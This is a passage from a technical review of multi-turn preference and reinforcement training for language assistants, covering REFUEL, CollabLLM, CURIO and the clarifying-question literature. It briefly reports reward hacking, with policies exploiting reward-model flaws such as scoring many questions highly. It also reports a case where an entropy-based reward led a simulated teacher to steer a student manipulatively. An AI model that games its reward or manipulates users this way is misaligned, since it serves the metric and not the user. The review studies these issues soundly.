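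The mathematics results support leaving the other party's words out of the loss, which makes sense in any conversation. They don't show that summed log-ratios are enough when a person replies. A person's intent is often uncertain, so a model's guess at it may be right or wrong by chance, and the loss can't represent that chance. The error is therefore likely to be largest where clarifying questions matter most. The *Beyond Single-Turn* survey by Li and colleagues also treats tool-using agents as a neighbouring field, with richer actions and different dynamics from plain dialogue.

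Newer work has mostly kept to predictable settings or moved away from DPO. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses DMPO to train computer terminal agents, pairing higher- and lower-scoring attempts in the same environment. *DRIFT* (2026) trains models to correct their answers and makes the feedback predictable by always sending the same message after a wrong answer. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) trains a film recommender, and the "preferences" in its title are users' tastes. Xiang, Pan and Wei use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a simulated user, and warn that errors in its feedback can accumulate over several turns.

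*RTPO* (2026) points out that a policy gradient based on a whole conversation's reward mixes a turn's contribution with later randomness, just as multi-turn DPO does. In a policy gradient, this adds noise that averages out over many conversations, but in multi-turn DPO it causes an error that remains however many pairs the model trains on. REFUEL fits differences in reward with a squared error, so the randomness averages out there too. In the subscription example, guessing earns 1 more than asking three quarters of the time and 7 less otherwise, so the average difference is −1, which is correct.

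## REFUEL and training on the model's own conversations, 2024

Training on recorded conversations leads to covariate shift, because a model in use continues from its own replies instead of the recorded ones. Its replies may differ in style or contain mistakes absent from the recordings, so a model can do well on its training data and still do badly in a conversation.

The idea comes from research on programs that imitate an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) used the example of learning to steer a car in a racing game. A good driver stays on the road, so recordings of good driving contain little about how to get back onto it. Once a program trained on these recordings makes a mistake, it faces a situation it never trained for and is likely to make another.

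If the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, it can make up to about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes when it acts on its own for $T$ steps. At an error rate of 2%, this limit is 0.5 mistakes over 5 steps and 8 over 20. If errors did not compound, the program would average 0.1 and 0.4 mistakes. DAgger addresses this by letting the program act, asking the expert what to do in every situation it reaches, and training on the answers. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could recover quickly from any mistake.

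### Evidence from language models

The $T^2\epsilon$ figure is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much language models' earlier errors reduce their later accuracy in practice. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. The model had a list that paired words with numbers, and at each turn it received a word and had to add its number to a running sum. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

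Reasoning doesn't always help, though. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a wrong attempt at combining four numbers to make 24, then tried it themselves. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than when it hadn't seen the attempt, even when it had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the shift directly in agents that fix software bugs (*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*). They turned each history into a vector and calculated the distance between a small model's histories and those of the larger model it had learned to imitate. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

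Applying DAgger to an assistant would require someone to write a good reply to every history the model produces. REFUEL, which Gao and colleagues published in October 2024, needs only a score for each finished conversation. The name is short for "regressing the relative future".

### One round of training

Each round repeats these steps for many opening messages:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ holds a conversation with a simulated user.
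2. The program picks one of the assistant's turns, $h$, at random, and goes back to the history $s_h$ just before it.
3. The policy writes a second reply, $y_h'$, to that history and continues with the simulated user to the end.
4. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
5. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h' \mid s_h)}\right) - \big(r(s_{H+1}) - r(s_{H+1}')\big)\right]^2$$

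The first part measures how much training has changed the relative odds of the two replies, and the second is the difference between their scores. The next round starts with new conversations generated by the updated policy, so the histories reflect the model's current behavior.

Suppose the conversations score 0.8 and 0.3, and the step size $\eta$ is 1. The loss is zero when the difference in log-ratios is 0.5, so the odds of the better reply relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. If the two replies were equally likely before, the better one now has 62% of their combined probability.

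The right step size depends on the scale of the rewards. Gao and colleagues used $\eta = 100$ in the first round of their main experiment and 10 in the second. A 0.01 difference between two scores calls for a factor of 2.7 in the first round and 1.1 in the second.

### Why the scores can replace a critic

In each round, REFUEL looks for the policy with the highest expected Q-value after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty has weight $1/\eta$, which takes the place of $\beta$, and the solution has the same form as in DPO:

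$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s_h) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid s_h)\, e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s_h, y)}}{Z(s_h)}$$

Both replies follow the same history, so the constant $Z(s_h)$ again cancels when we solve for the two Q-values and subtract one from the other. The difference in log-ratios, divided by $\eta$, should therefore equal the difference in Q-values.

Those Q-values are unknown, but each finished conversation is a rollout whose score equals the Q-value on average. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its targets, so fitting the noisy differences in score also fits the difference in Q-values, without the separate critic that ArCHer trains.

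For example, suppose the two replies have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.5. One pair of rollouts scores 0.8 and 0.3, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7 because the user reacted differently. The differences are 0.5 and −0.3, which average to 0.1, the true difference in Q-values. A lucky user reply therefore adds noise to REFUEL's training, but not the bias that the luck terms cause in multi-turn DPO. In practice the policy rolls out each reply only once, so the differences have to average out across similar replies in different conversations.

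Learning differences is also easier than learning values. If a user is already angry, every reply may have a low value, and a critic has to learn how low. REFUEL only has to learn which reply is better and by how much. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, this requires a strictly weaker assumption about what the model can represent than an older method does, which estimates the Q-values. In their example, two replies both have a value of 1. A restricted linear model cannot represent that value, but it can represent the difference, which is zero.

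The regression comes from *REBEL* (2024), a single-turn method by some of the same researchers. REFUEL extends it to multiple turns by picking a turn at random and generating the rest of the conversation from there.

### What the guarantee covers

Gao and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds is nearly as good as any policy that the training conversations cover. The possible shortfall is proportional to

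$$H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_y\, \epsilon}$$

where $H$ is the number of assistant turns and $\epsilon$ is now the average squared error in the predicted differences. The two $C$ factors measure coverage. $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often the better policy would reach a history and how often the policies in training reach it. $C_y$ is the same ratio for replies.

Suppose that at some point in a conversation, the better policy asks a clarifying question 20% of the time and the current policy does so 0.1% of the time. Then $C_y$ is at least 200, and the second term is at least 14 times as large as it would be with a ratio of 1. If the current policy never asks, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. So training on the model's own conversations solves the mismatch in histories, but it can't reinforce good replies that the model never tries.

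The theorem also assumes that training starts from a policy that picks replies uniformly at random, but the main experiment started from Llama 3. It ran for two rounds, too few for the first term to become small. The evidence that REFUEL works therefore comes from the experimental results rather than the theorem.

### Whose histories, and which turns

The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on opening messages from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. Llama 3.1 70B played the user and was prompted to write the next question with a one-sentence reason for asking it. The reward model ArmoRM scored the conversations.

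The baselines differ in whether they train on recorded histories or the model's own, and in whether they train only the last reply or replies at any turn, which are scored by how the conversation ends. Gao and colleagues combined these choices with DPO, REBEL and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled reply's reward with the rewards of the others.

For testing, each model held five-turn conversations from 500 openings. GPT-4 compared these conversations with ones by the original Llama 3 8B, which would score 50% against itself. The table gives the win rates at each turn. The trained models all learned from replies they wrote themselves, even when the conversation history was recorded.

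| Model or method | Histories | Replies trained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| DPO | Recorded | Last | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | Recorded | Any turn | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO | Own | Last | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
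| REBEL | Recorded | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Recorded | Any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | Own | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, round 1 | Own | Any turn | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL, round 2 | Own | Any turn | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. If we treat two methods' results as independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of less than 6 points could easily be due to chance.

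At turn five, REFUEL's 59.4% is clearly higher than the scores of the original model and of REBEL trained on the last reply to recorded histories. Its leads over the other two versions of REBEL could be chance. So could its lead over Llama 3.1 70B on the last two turns, although Gao and colleagues present this as one of their main results. The 70B model clearly leads on the first two turns and has the higher average. REFUEL also trails several other baselines at turn one, but those gaps could be chance.

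The four REBEL-style combinations use the same loss, so comparing them gives the best estimate of how much each change helps. From an average of 51.5%, using the model's own histories adds 2.7 points, and so does training replies at any turn for their later effects. REFUEL does both and adds about 5 points. Both changes also raised the average with DPO and RLOO, so it is more certain that they help than by how much.

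Gao and colleagues also claim that training the last reply on the model's own histories beats training every turn on recorded ones. The two methods are practically tied for REBEL, but for RLOO, training every turn on recorded histories does better, at 50.2% against 48.0%.

Some of the improvement on late turns may come from training on more long conversations, rather than from using the model's own histories. For the recorded-history versions of REBEL, 54% of the training conversations had one turn and about 3% had five. When the model generated its own histories, each length from one to five turns made up about 20%. Each set had 64,100 conversations, so the recorded set included roughly 2,000 five-turn conversations and the model-generated set about 12,800. Training on the same mix of lengths in both cases would separate the two effects.

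REFUEL's win rate against the original model may rise over a conversation because the original model gets worse, even if REFUEL's replies don't improve. In the samples that Gao and colleagues compared, REFUEL's replies were the most concise, while the baselines tended to redo calculations from earlier turns. But one of REFUEL's samples begins by wrongly converting 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm. The win rates measure GPT-4's preferences, not how many problems the models solved.

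The simulated user had no private goal for the assistant to discover, so the assistant had little to gain from asking a clarifying question. The experiment tests how well a model handles follow-up questions, but provides little evidence about when it should ask for clarification.

### Questions fixed in advance

In the second setting, the user's messages came from recorded conversations and stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. If the assistant asked which Georgia the user meant, the next message would still be the one the user had written in answer to a different reply. The model's own earlier replies remained in the history, so this setting tested covariate shift without a simulated user.

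Gao and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B here, with a different reward model. They used UltraInteract and Anthropic's dialogues, where people wrote the user's messages. The win rates against the original model over whole conversations were:

| Method | Histories | Replies trained | Anthropic dialogues | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Recorded | Last | 79.6% | 70.4% |
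| REBEL | Recorded | Any turn | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| REBEL | Own | Last | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| REFUEL | Own | Any turn | 82.8% | 79.6% |

REFUEL's lead over the best REBEL version is clear on UltraInteract but not on Anthropic's dialogues. Since the user's messages are fixed, the advantage must come from better individual replies or from how the model's replies affect its later ones.

On UltraInteract, training every turn on recorded histories left REBEL well below the original model, and RLOO did just as badly, at 33.3%. The same approach had helped both methods in the first setting. Rewarding later effects is therefore not enough to ensure improvement when the model being trained did not generate the histories.

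### Keeping the histories without copying the mistakes

A model can learn from its own histories without imitating everything in them. Lauffer and colleagues let a 32-billion-parameter model start fixing a bug, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet take over at a random turn. They kept only successful attempts and trained the smaller model on Claude's turns alone. Training on this data together with attempts Claude made from start to finish raised the share of test problems solved from 31.2% to 40.0%. Training on about the same number of attempts by Claude alone gave 36.0%, though with 500 test problems the difference could be chance. When the smaller model was also trained to imitate its own turns, the score fell to 31.8%, even though those attempts had succeeded. REFUEL also trains on the model's own replies, but it compares each with an alternative and can make the worse one less likely.

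Training on the model's own conversations doesn't correct a faulty reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared single-turn training on recorded histories with multi-turn training on the model's own. In both cases, scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. The policy exploited many of the same weaknesses in the reward model, including higher scores for replies that asked several questions at once. A policy could therefore learn to ask more questions without learning when a question is useful.

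REFUEL's second branch also makes it impractical to train with real users, who can't restart a conversation from the middle. *Iterative Policy Optimization* needs no second branch, because its learned Q-function scores new replies. This could work with logs from real users, but if the deployed model nearly always writes the same reply, the logs contain little evidence about alternatives. The paper suggests varying the tone or length of the assistant's replies to collect more evidence, but the resulting conversations would no longer come from the policy being evaluated.

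To save compute, *DRIFT* samples conversations only once, from a fixed reference policy, and trains the model to imitate them, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The paper reports results as good as or better than multi-turn reinforcement learning, with about as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. But the user in its setup always sends the same message after a wrong answer, which limits how far new conversation histories can differ from the sampled ones. With users who react to what the assistant writes, the mismatch between the training histories and the model's own could return as the model moves away from the reference policy.

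## Simulated future turns as a reward for asking and collaborating, 2024–2026

In the month REFUEL appeared, Zhang and colleagues published a method in which every simulated user wants one specific answer and the assistant has to find out which. The simulated user in REFUEL's main experiment had no such private goal. CollabLLM and CURIO followed in 2025. All of these methods have a language model write the user's next message, then use what happens to score the assistant's reply. A clarifying question can therefore earn credit for what follows it, even though it gives the user nothing by itself.

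### Labels from the finished exchange

The question "Who is the highest paid football player?" has different answers for soccer and American football. In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, and Gemini answered with the quarterback Joe Burrow. Neither asked which sport the user meant. Zhang and colleagues used questions people had typed into Google. Human annotators had recorded one or more correct answers to each question, and the researchers treated each answer as representing a different user.

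For each training question, the model drafts six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Every simulated user replies to each clarifying question, the model answers, and a program checks whether that user got the answer they wanted. Each draft's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted, either directly or after clarification. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring draft, with ties going to the direct answer. Zhang and colleagues simulated all the users, though human raters could take their place.

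Averaging over users corrects the error described earlier, in which raters' separate choices favour a packing list for the likelier Georgia even when asking is better overall. The list now scores $p$, the probability of the likelier meaning, and the question scores 0.95. However, only the tie rule penalises taking up the user's time, so asking is preferred until $p$ reaches 0.95. In the original example, which deducted 0.1 per extra message, the break-even point was 0.79.

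Zhang and colleagues first tested models that always ask a clarifying question. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 questions. F1 measures how well the model's answers match the ones the users wanted. The standard reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitation of example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
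| DPO with the standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO with outcomes after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring outcomes added 4.4 to 5.6 points over the standard reward model. But asking a clarifying question helped just as much when the original question was unambiguous. With Llama 2, asking raised the score from 25.4 for direct answers to 38.3 on unambiguous questions, and from 16.8 to 28.2 on ambiguous ones. One likely reason is that GPT-4, which played the user in the tests, could see the right answer when it replied. Replies that contained the answer counted as failures, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating the answer. Someone who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints.

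Another version of the model could choose whether to ask for clarification. With Llama 2, it asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often at random. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. These figures imply that it asked for clarification on about 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the unambiguous ones. The model learned to write better clarifying questions but learned little about when to ask them.

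### CollabLLM's reward

Simulating one reply is enough for a factual question, but someone writing an article may reveal what they want over many messages. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, therefore simulated several messages ahead. Their "multiturn-aware reward" for a reply $y_h$ to the history $s_h$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(y_h \mid s_h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(s_h, y_h, f \mid g)\big]$$

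where $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a simulated continuation of the conversation. This is a Q-value estimated by rollouts, for a user whose goal the simulator knows. The score of the resulting conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(t,g) - \min\big(\lambda N(t),\, 1\big) + E(t)$$

$S$ is task success, measured by extracting the assistant's solution and comparing it with a reference or running tests on it. $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $E$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

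In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply contains code that also removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks which method the user prefers. A judge that rated each message's helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question included no code. After two simulated exchanges, the question had led to correct code and earned a much higher reward.

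The price per token makes questions cheap and wrong guesses expensive. For coding and mathematics, $\lambda$ was 0.0005. Suppose a packing list has 300 tokens and a clarifying question and its answer have 40 between them. The list then costs 0.15 and the question 0.02. A wrong guess is worth only 0.1, because the assistant recovers with probability 0.4 and the user has to read two lists. Leaving out $E$ and the few tokens in the user's correction,

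$$Q(\text{guess}) = 0.85\,p + 0.1\,(1-p), \qquad Q(\text{ask}) = 0.95 - 0.17 = 0.78$$

Guessing earns a higher reward than asking once $p$ is above about 0.91. But the judge's instructions reserve the top interactivity rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". If asking raises $E$ by more than 0.07, it earns a higher reward than guessing even when the meaning is certain.

The token penalty also stops growing at 1, which a conversation reaches after 2,000 tokens at this rate. In the mathematics tests, every model averaged more than 2,000 tokens per conversation, so giving the user more to read late in a conversation could add no penalty.

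### Look-ahead and training

For each candidate reply, Wu and colleagues sampled three continuations of up to two exchanges each. This requires up to six simulated user messages and six more assistant replies, plus scoring, whereas an ordinary reward model just scores the candidate once. A third exchange would raise both counts to nine. In document-editing tests, looking further ahead generally improved results, and rewards without look-ahead did worse. Wu and colleagues chose two exchanges as a compromise between results and computation. A question therefore gets no credit for task success if its benefit appears only after the second exchange.

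The multiturn-aware reward guided both the creation of training data and online training. GPT-4o wrote several replies at each point in a conversation, and the program ranked them by their rewards. It then added the best reply and the first simulated exchange after it to the conversation and repeated the process, producing 500 conversations for each task. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the best replies, while offline DPO used pairs of better and worse ones. In the online versions, the model being trained wrote its own replies. PPO started from the fine-tuned model and optimized the multiturn-aware reward, and online DPO started from the offline DPO model and used newly ranked pairs.

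DPO can wrongly favour guessing over asking, because all three continuations share one goal. In the subscription example, a right guess would score higher than the question in every continuation, so three quarters of the preference pairs would favour guessing, however many continuations the program sampled. PPO avoids this error because it averages rewards across customers. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by averaging over users before forming a pair. The problem should be small for article writing, where the assistant has almost no chance of guessing everything the user wants.

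### Which gains people judged

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 100 articles, 600 coding problems and 200 hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini played the user and was told to start with vague requests. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions, and the model trained with online DPO. Interactivity is scored from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM | Scored by |
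|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: similarity to the goal | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | Program |
| Coding: solutions that pass tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% | Program |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% | Language model |
| Interactivity, articles | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | Language model |
| Interactivity, coding | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 | Language model |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 | Language model |

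The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative improvements over the prompted model. Correct answers rose from 25 to 33 in mathematics and from 66 to 78 in coding. Either difference could be due to chance, but all four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, so some improvement is likely. The 46.3% gain in interactivity is less informative because training rewarded interactivity directly.

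The evidence from human participants covers only writing tasks. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each participant had at least eight exchanges with the assistant, then rated the document and the interaction out of 10. With CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or higher, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The share who found the interaction highly engaging was 63.8% with CollabLLM and 42.6% with the original model. Participants using CollabLLM also spent 10.4% less time than those using the original model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one.

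The abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This matches the difference between 56.9% and 39.3%, so it is probably an increase in the share of very high ratings for the document, not in the average rating. Judging from the percentages, each of those two assistants had about 60 participants, so the difference is about two standard errors, near the usual threshold for significance.

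The study's instructions also favoured an assistant that asks questions. Wu and colleagues told participants not to paste in all the notes they had made about their document at once, and encouraged them to answer the assistant's questions. Someone who would rather give all the details in the first message might benefit less from such an assistant. Asking more questions also did not always please participants. One complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM received a similar complaint about repeating information, but others liked being made to think of things they hadn't considered.

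### Rewarding what the assistant learns about the user

A long conversation with a single final reward gives little guidance about which questions were useful. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, added a reward at each assistant turn for learning about the user. Their method, CURIO, uses a separate user model that reads the conversation after each user reply and assigns a probability to every possible type of user. In one version, the reward for a turn is

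$$r_t = \log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*)$$

where $u^*$ is the user's true type and $b_t(u^*)$ is the probability the user model gives it before the turn. If a question raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the assistant earns 0.47. If a later exchange misleads the user model and the probability falls to 0.4, the assistant loses 0.69. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the change from the first estimate to the last, so asking for the same information again earns nothing. The reward doesn't charge for wasted questions either. This form, known as potential-based reward shaping, is meant to make good policies easier to find without changing which policy is best.

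Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant when the user model became more certain, whether or not the model was right. Suppose there are two types of student and the user model's probability for the true one falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The user model is now more certain, so the assistant earns 0.49 for the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Under the formula above, it would lose 2.3. This reward led to what they call "controlling behavior". A teacher kept insisting on hands-on lessons although the student had asked for stories, apparently because this made the user model more certain that the student was a hands-on learner. Rewarding accuracy prevents this, but it requires a label for the user's true type, which is available for simulated users and rarely for real ones.

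CURIO did best on a task where success depended on learning about the user. A simulated health adviser had to recommend the exercise plan that matched a user's hidden profile. The fine-tuned model succeeded 54% of the time, multi-turn RLHF with only a final reward reached 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5%. CURIO also did better with users it hadn't been trained on. Wan and colleagues suspect that the model trained with only a final reward memorised links between superficial details and particular plans.

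They also used Education Dialogue, the teaching simulation from the main MTPO experiment, where a teacher has to discover how a student likes to learn. In Gemini's pairwise comparisons, all the accuracy-based rewards made the teacher better at adapting to the student, but some made the lessons worse overall. The reward in the formula produced lessons that Gemini rated significantly higher than those from ordinary multi-turn RLHF. The experiment doesn't show whether real students would agree, since a language model both played the students and judged the lessons.

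### When the assistant asks too much

After training on coding conversations, CollabLLM also asked for clarification more often when Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 15% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones.

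Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous requests are. Wu and colleagues average the accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous requests, which gives CollabLLM 62.6% and the original model 53.3%. If only one request in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 30 questions per hundred requests, 25 of them unnecessary. It would choose correctly between asking and answering 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the original model.

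*Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same side effect in a larger training programme. The developers trained an agent on tasks that included customer-service and personal-assistant work with simulated users who left out necessary information. The agent then began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in other conversations. The developers added two penalties to the preference-based reward. One was for unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other was for withholding content, which included asking for clarification instead of answering. They set the strength of each penalty according to how often it agreed with human labels.

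The agent asked questions less often, but the report does not show that it still asked the useful ones. A penalty for "clarifying instead of answering" could bring back the original problem if the grader scores the question without seeing the conversation that would follow.

Counting questions is a rough measure of the burden on the user. Zhang (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, also penalized questions that a language model rated as hard to read or not worth asking. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with the resulting measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. Across eight models in four customer-service settings, a limit of one to three questions reduced the measured burden by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. Most of the benefit therefore came from a few questions, although a fixed limit could still block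 an important one.

*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a travel-planning test in which a simulated user rates each of the agent's actions for progress and leaves when its patience runs out. The test measures user effort by combining the number of turns the user leads with the number of tokens they process. Counting tokens alone would treat one long message and ten short interruptions of the same total length as equal effort.

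Later training methods handle these drawbacks differently. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) penalizes both the number of turns and the length of the messages, so even a short question incurs a penalty. *SpeakRL* (2025) has a language model rate the quality of clarifying questions, and reports higher task success with shorter conversations.

*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives a bonus for asking questions only if the final answer is correct, and reduces the bonus for inefficient conversations. But if any question qualifies, a correct answer with an unnecessary question can still earn more than the same answer without one.

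*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards a question for how much the exchange raises the log-probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a frozen language model. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is $\log 3$, about 1.1. A question can earn little if the answer was already obvious. Freezing the model keeps the measure from shifting as the policy changes, but the model's estimates may not match the information the policy needs. The method also needs a reference answer for each training prompt, which an open-ended request like a cover letter doesn't have.

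Instead of asking or guessing, the assistant in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* can give an answer that covers several interpretations, and the simulated user picks out the relevant part. For the packing list, it could write one list for each Georgia. The user would have more to read but wouldn't have to reply, which may be worthwhile for two short lists but not for two long reports.

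## Why models get lost when a task is spread over several turns, 2025–2026

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models do at a task when the user explains it bit by bit instead of all at once. The grounding studies and REFUEL's tests did not measure this. The grounding studies counted how often assistants ask questions, and REFUEL's tests compared win rates turn by turn. The paper first appeared in 2025 and became the standard evidence that assistants handle conversations badly.

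### Cutting an instruction into pieces

One task is a school mathematics problem. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. In the divided version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then gives the building rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

A language model split each instruction into pieces and reworded them as messages a user might type. To check that no information was lost, the researchers put all the pieces into one message, both in order and shuffled. They kept an instruction only if a model scored at least 80% as well on each version as on the original. Two of the researchers then reviewed every split instruction by hand. This gave 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks.

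For most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the assistant's last reply, so a good clarifying question would usually get the relevant detail. Nobody told the assistant that more details were coming. The program scored each answer the assistant attempted, and the best score counted for the whole conversation. This rule favours the divided version, because a model that gets the whole instruction at once has only one try.

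Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each setting. That came to more than 200,000 conversations. Averaging their published scores over the models gives:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
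| Calls to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of many documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Every model did worse on average when a task was spread over several turns. The mean relative loss was 39%, and strong models lost about as much as weak ones (36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38% for Llama 3.1 8B). The average score over all six tasks fell from about 66 to 39. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90 to 65, which can't be the six-task average, though that drop is also about 25 points.

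### Aptitude and unreliability

Running each instruction ten times let the researchers ask whether models had become worse at their best or just less consistent. They call the 90th percentile of the ten scores the model's aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

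These invented scores for one instruction show how the measures work:

| Setting | Ten scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 55, 55, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80, 80 | 68.5 | 80 | 25 |
| Several turns | 15, 15, 20, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60, 68, 68 | 40.1 | 68 | 53 |

Spreading a task over several turns makes a model's best runs slightly worse and its worst runs much worse. On average, aptitude falls by 15% and unreliability rises by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from inconsistency. A model that goes wrong early in a conversation does not recover.

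The contrast comes partly from the scoring, because four of the six tasks allow only scores of 0 or 100. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs with one message but in six of ten over several turns, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Its aptitude would still be 100 if it succeeded in only two of the ten. So the small loss of aptitude means that models can still solve most of these problems at least some of the time, but it does not show that their skill is almost intact.

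### What the controls rule out

Models kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Having several turns doesn't explain it by itself either, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation valid, whereas a new requirement for a program can change the whole solution.

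Another possibility is that models forget what the user wrote earlier. To test this, Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat all the earlier pieces of the task in every message. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 90.9 it achieved with all the pieces in one message. In a different test, the user listed all the requirements again only at the end, after telling the model its answers had been wrong, and the score rose to 76.6.

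At that point, the model had the same requirements as in the single message, plus a transcript of its own failed attempts. Out of every 100 conversations, 40.9 had failed, and the recap fixed 17.5 of those, or 43%. At least 78% of the failed conversations would have succeeded if they had started afresh with all the pieces in one message, because that setting fails only 9.1% of the time overall. The old replies themselves therefore seem to hurt performance. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask for a summary of their requirements and paste it into a new conversation.

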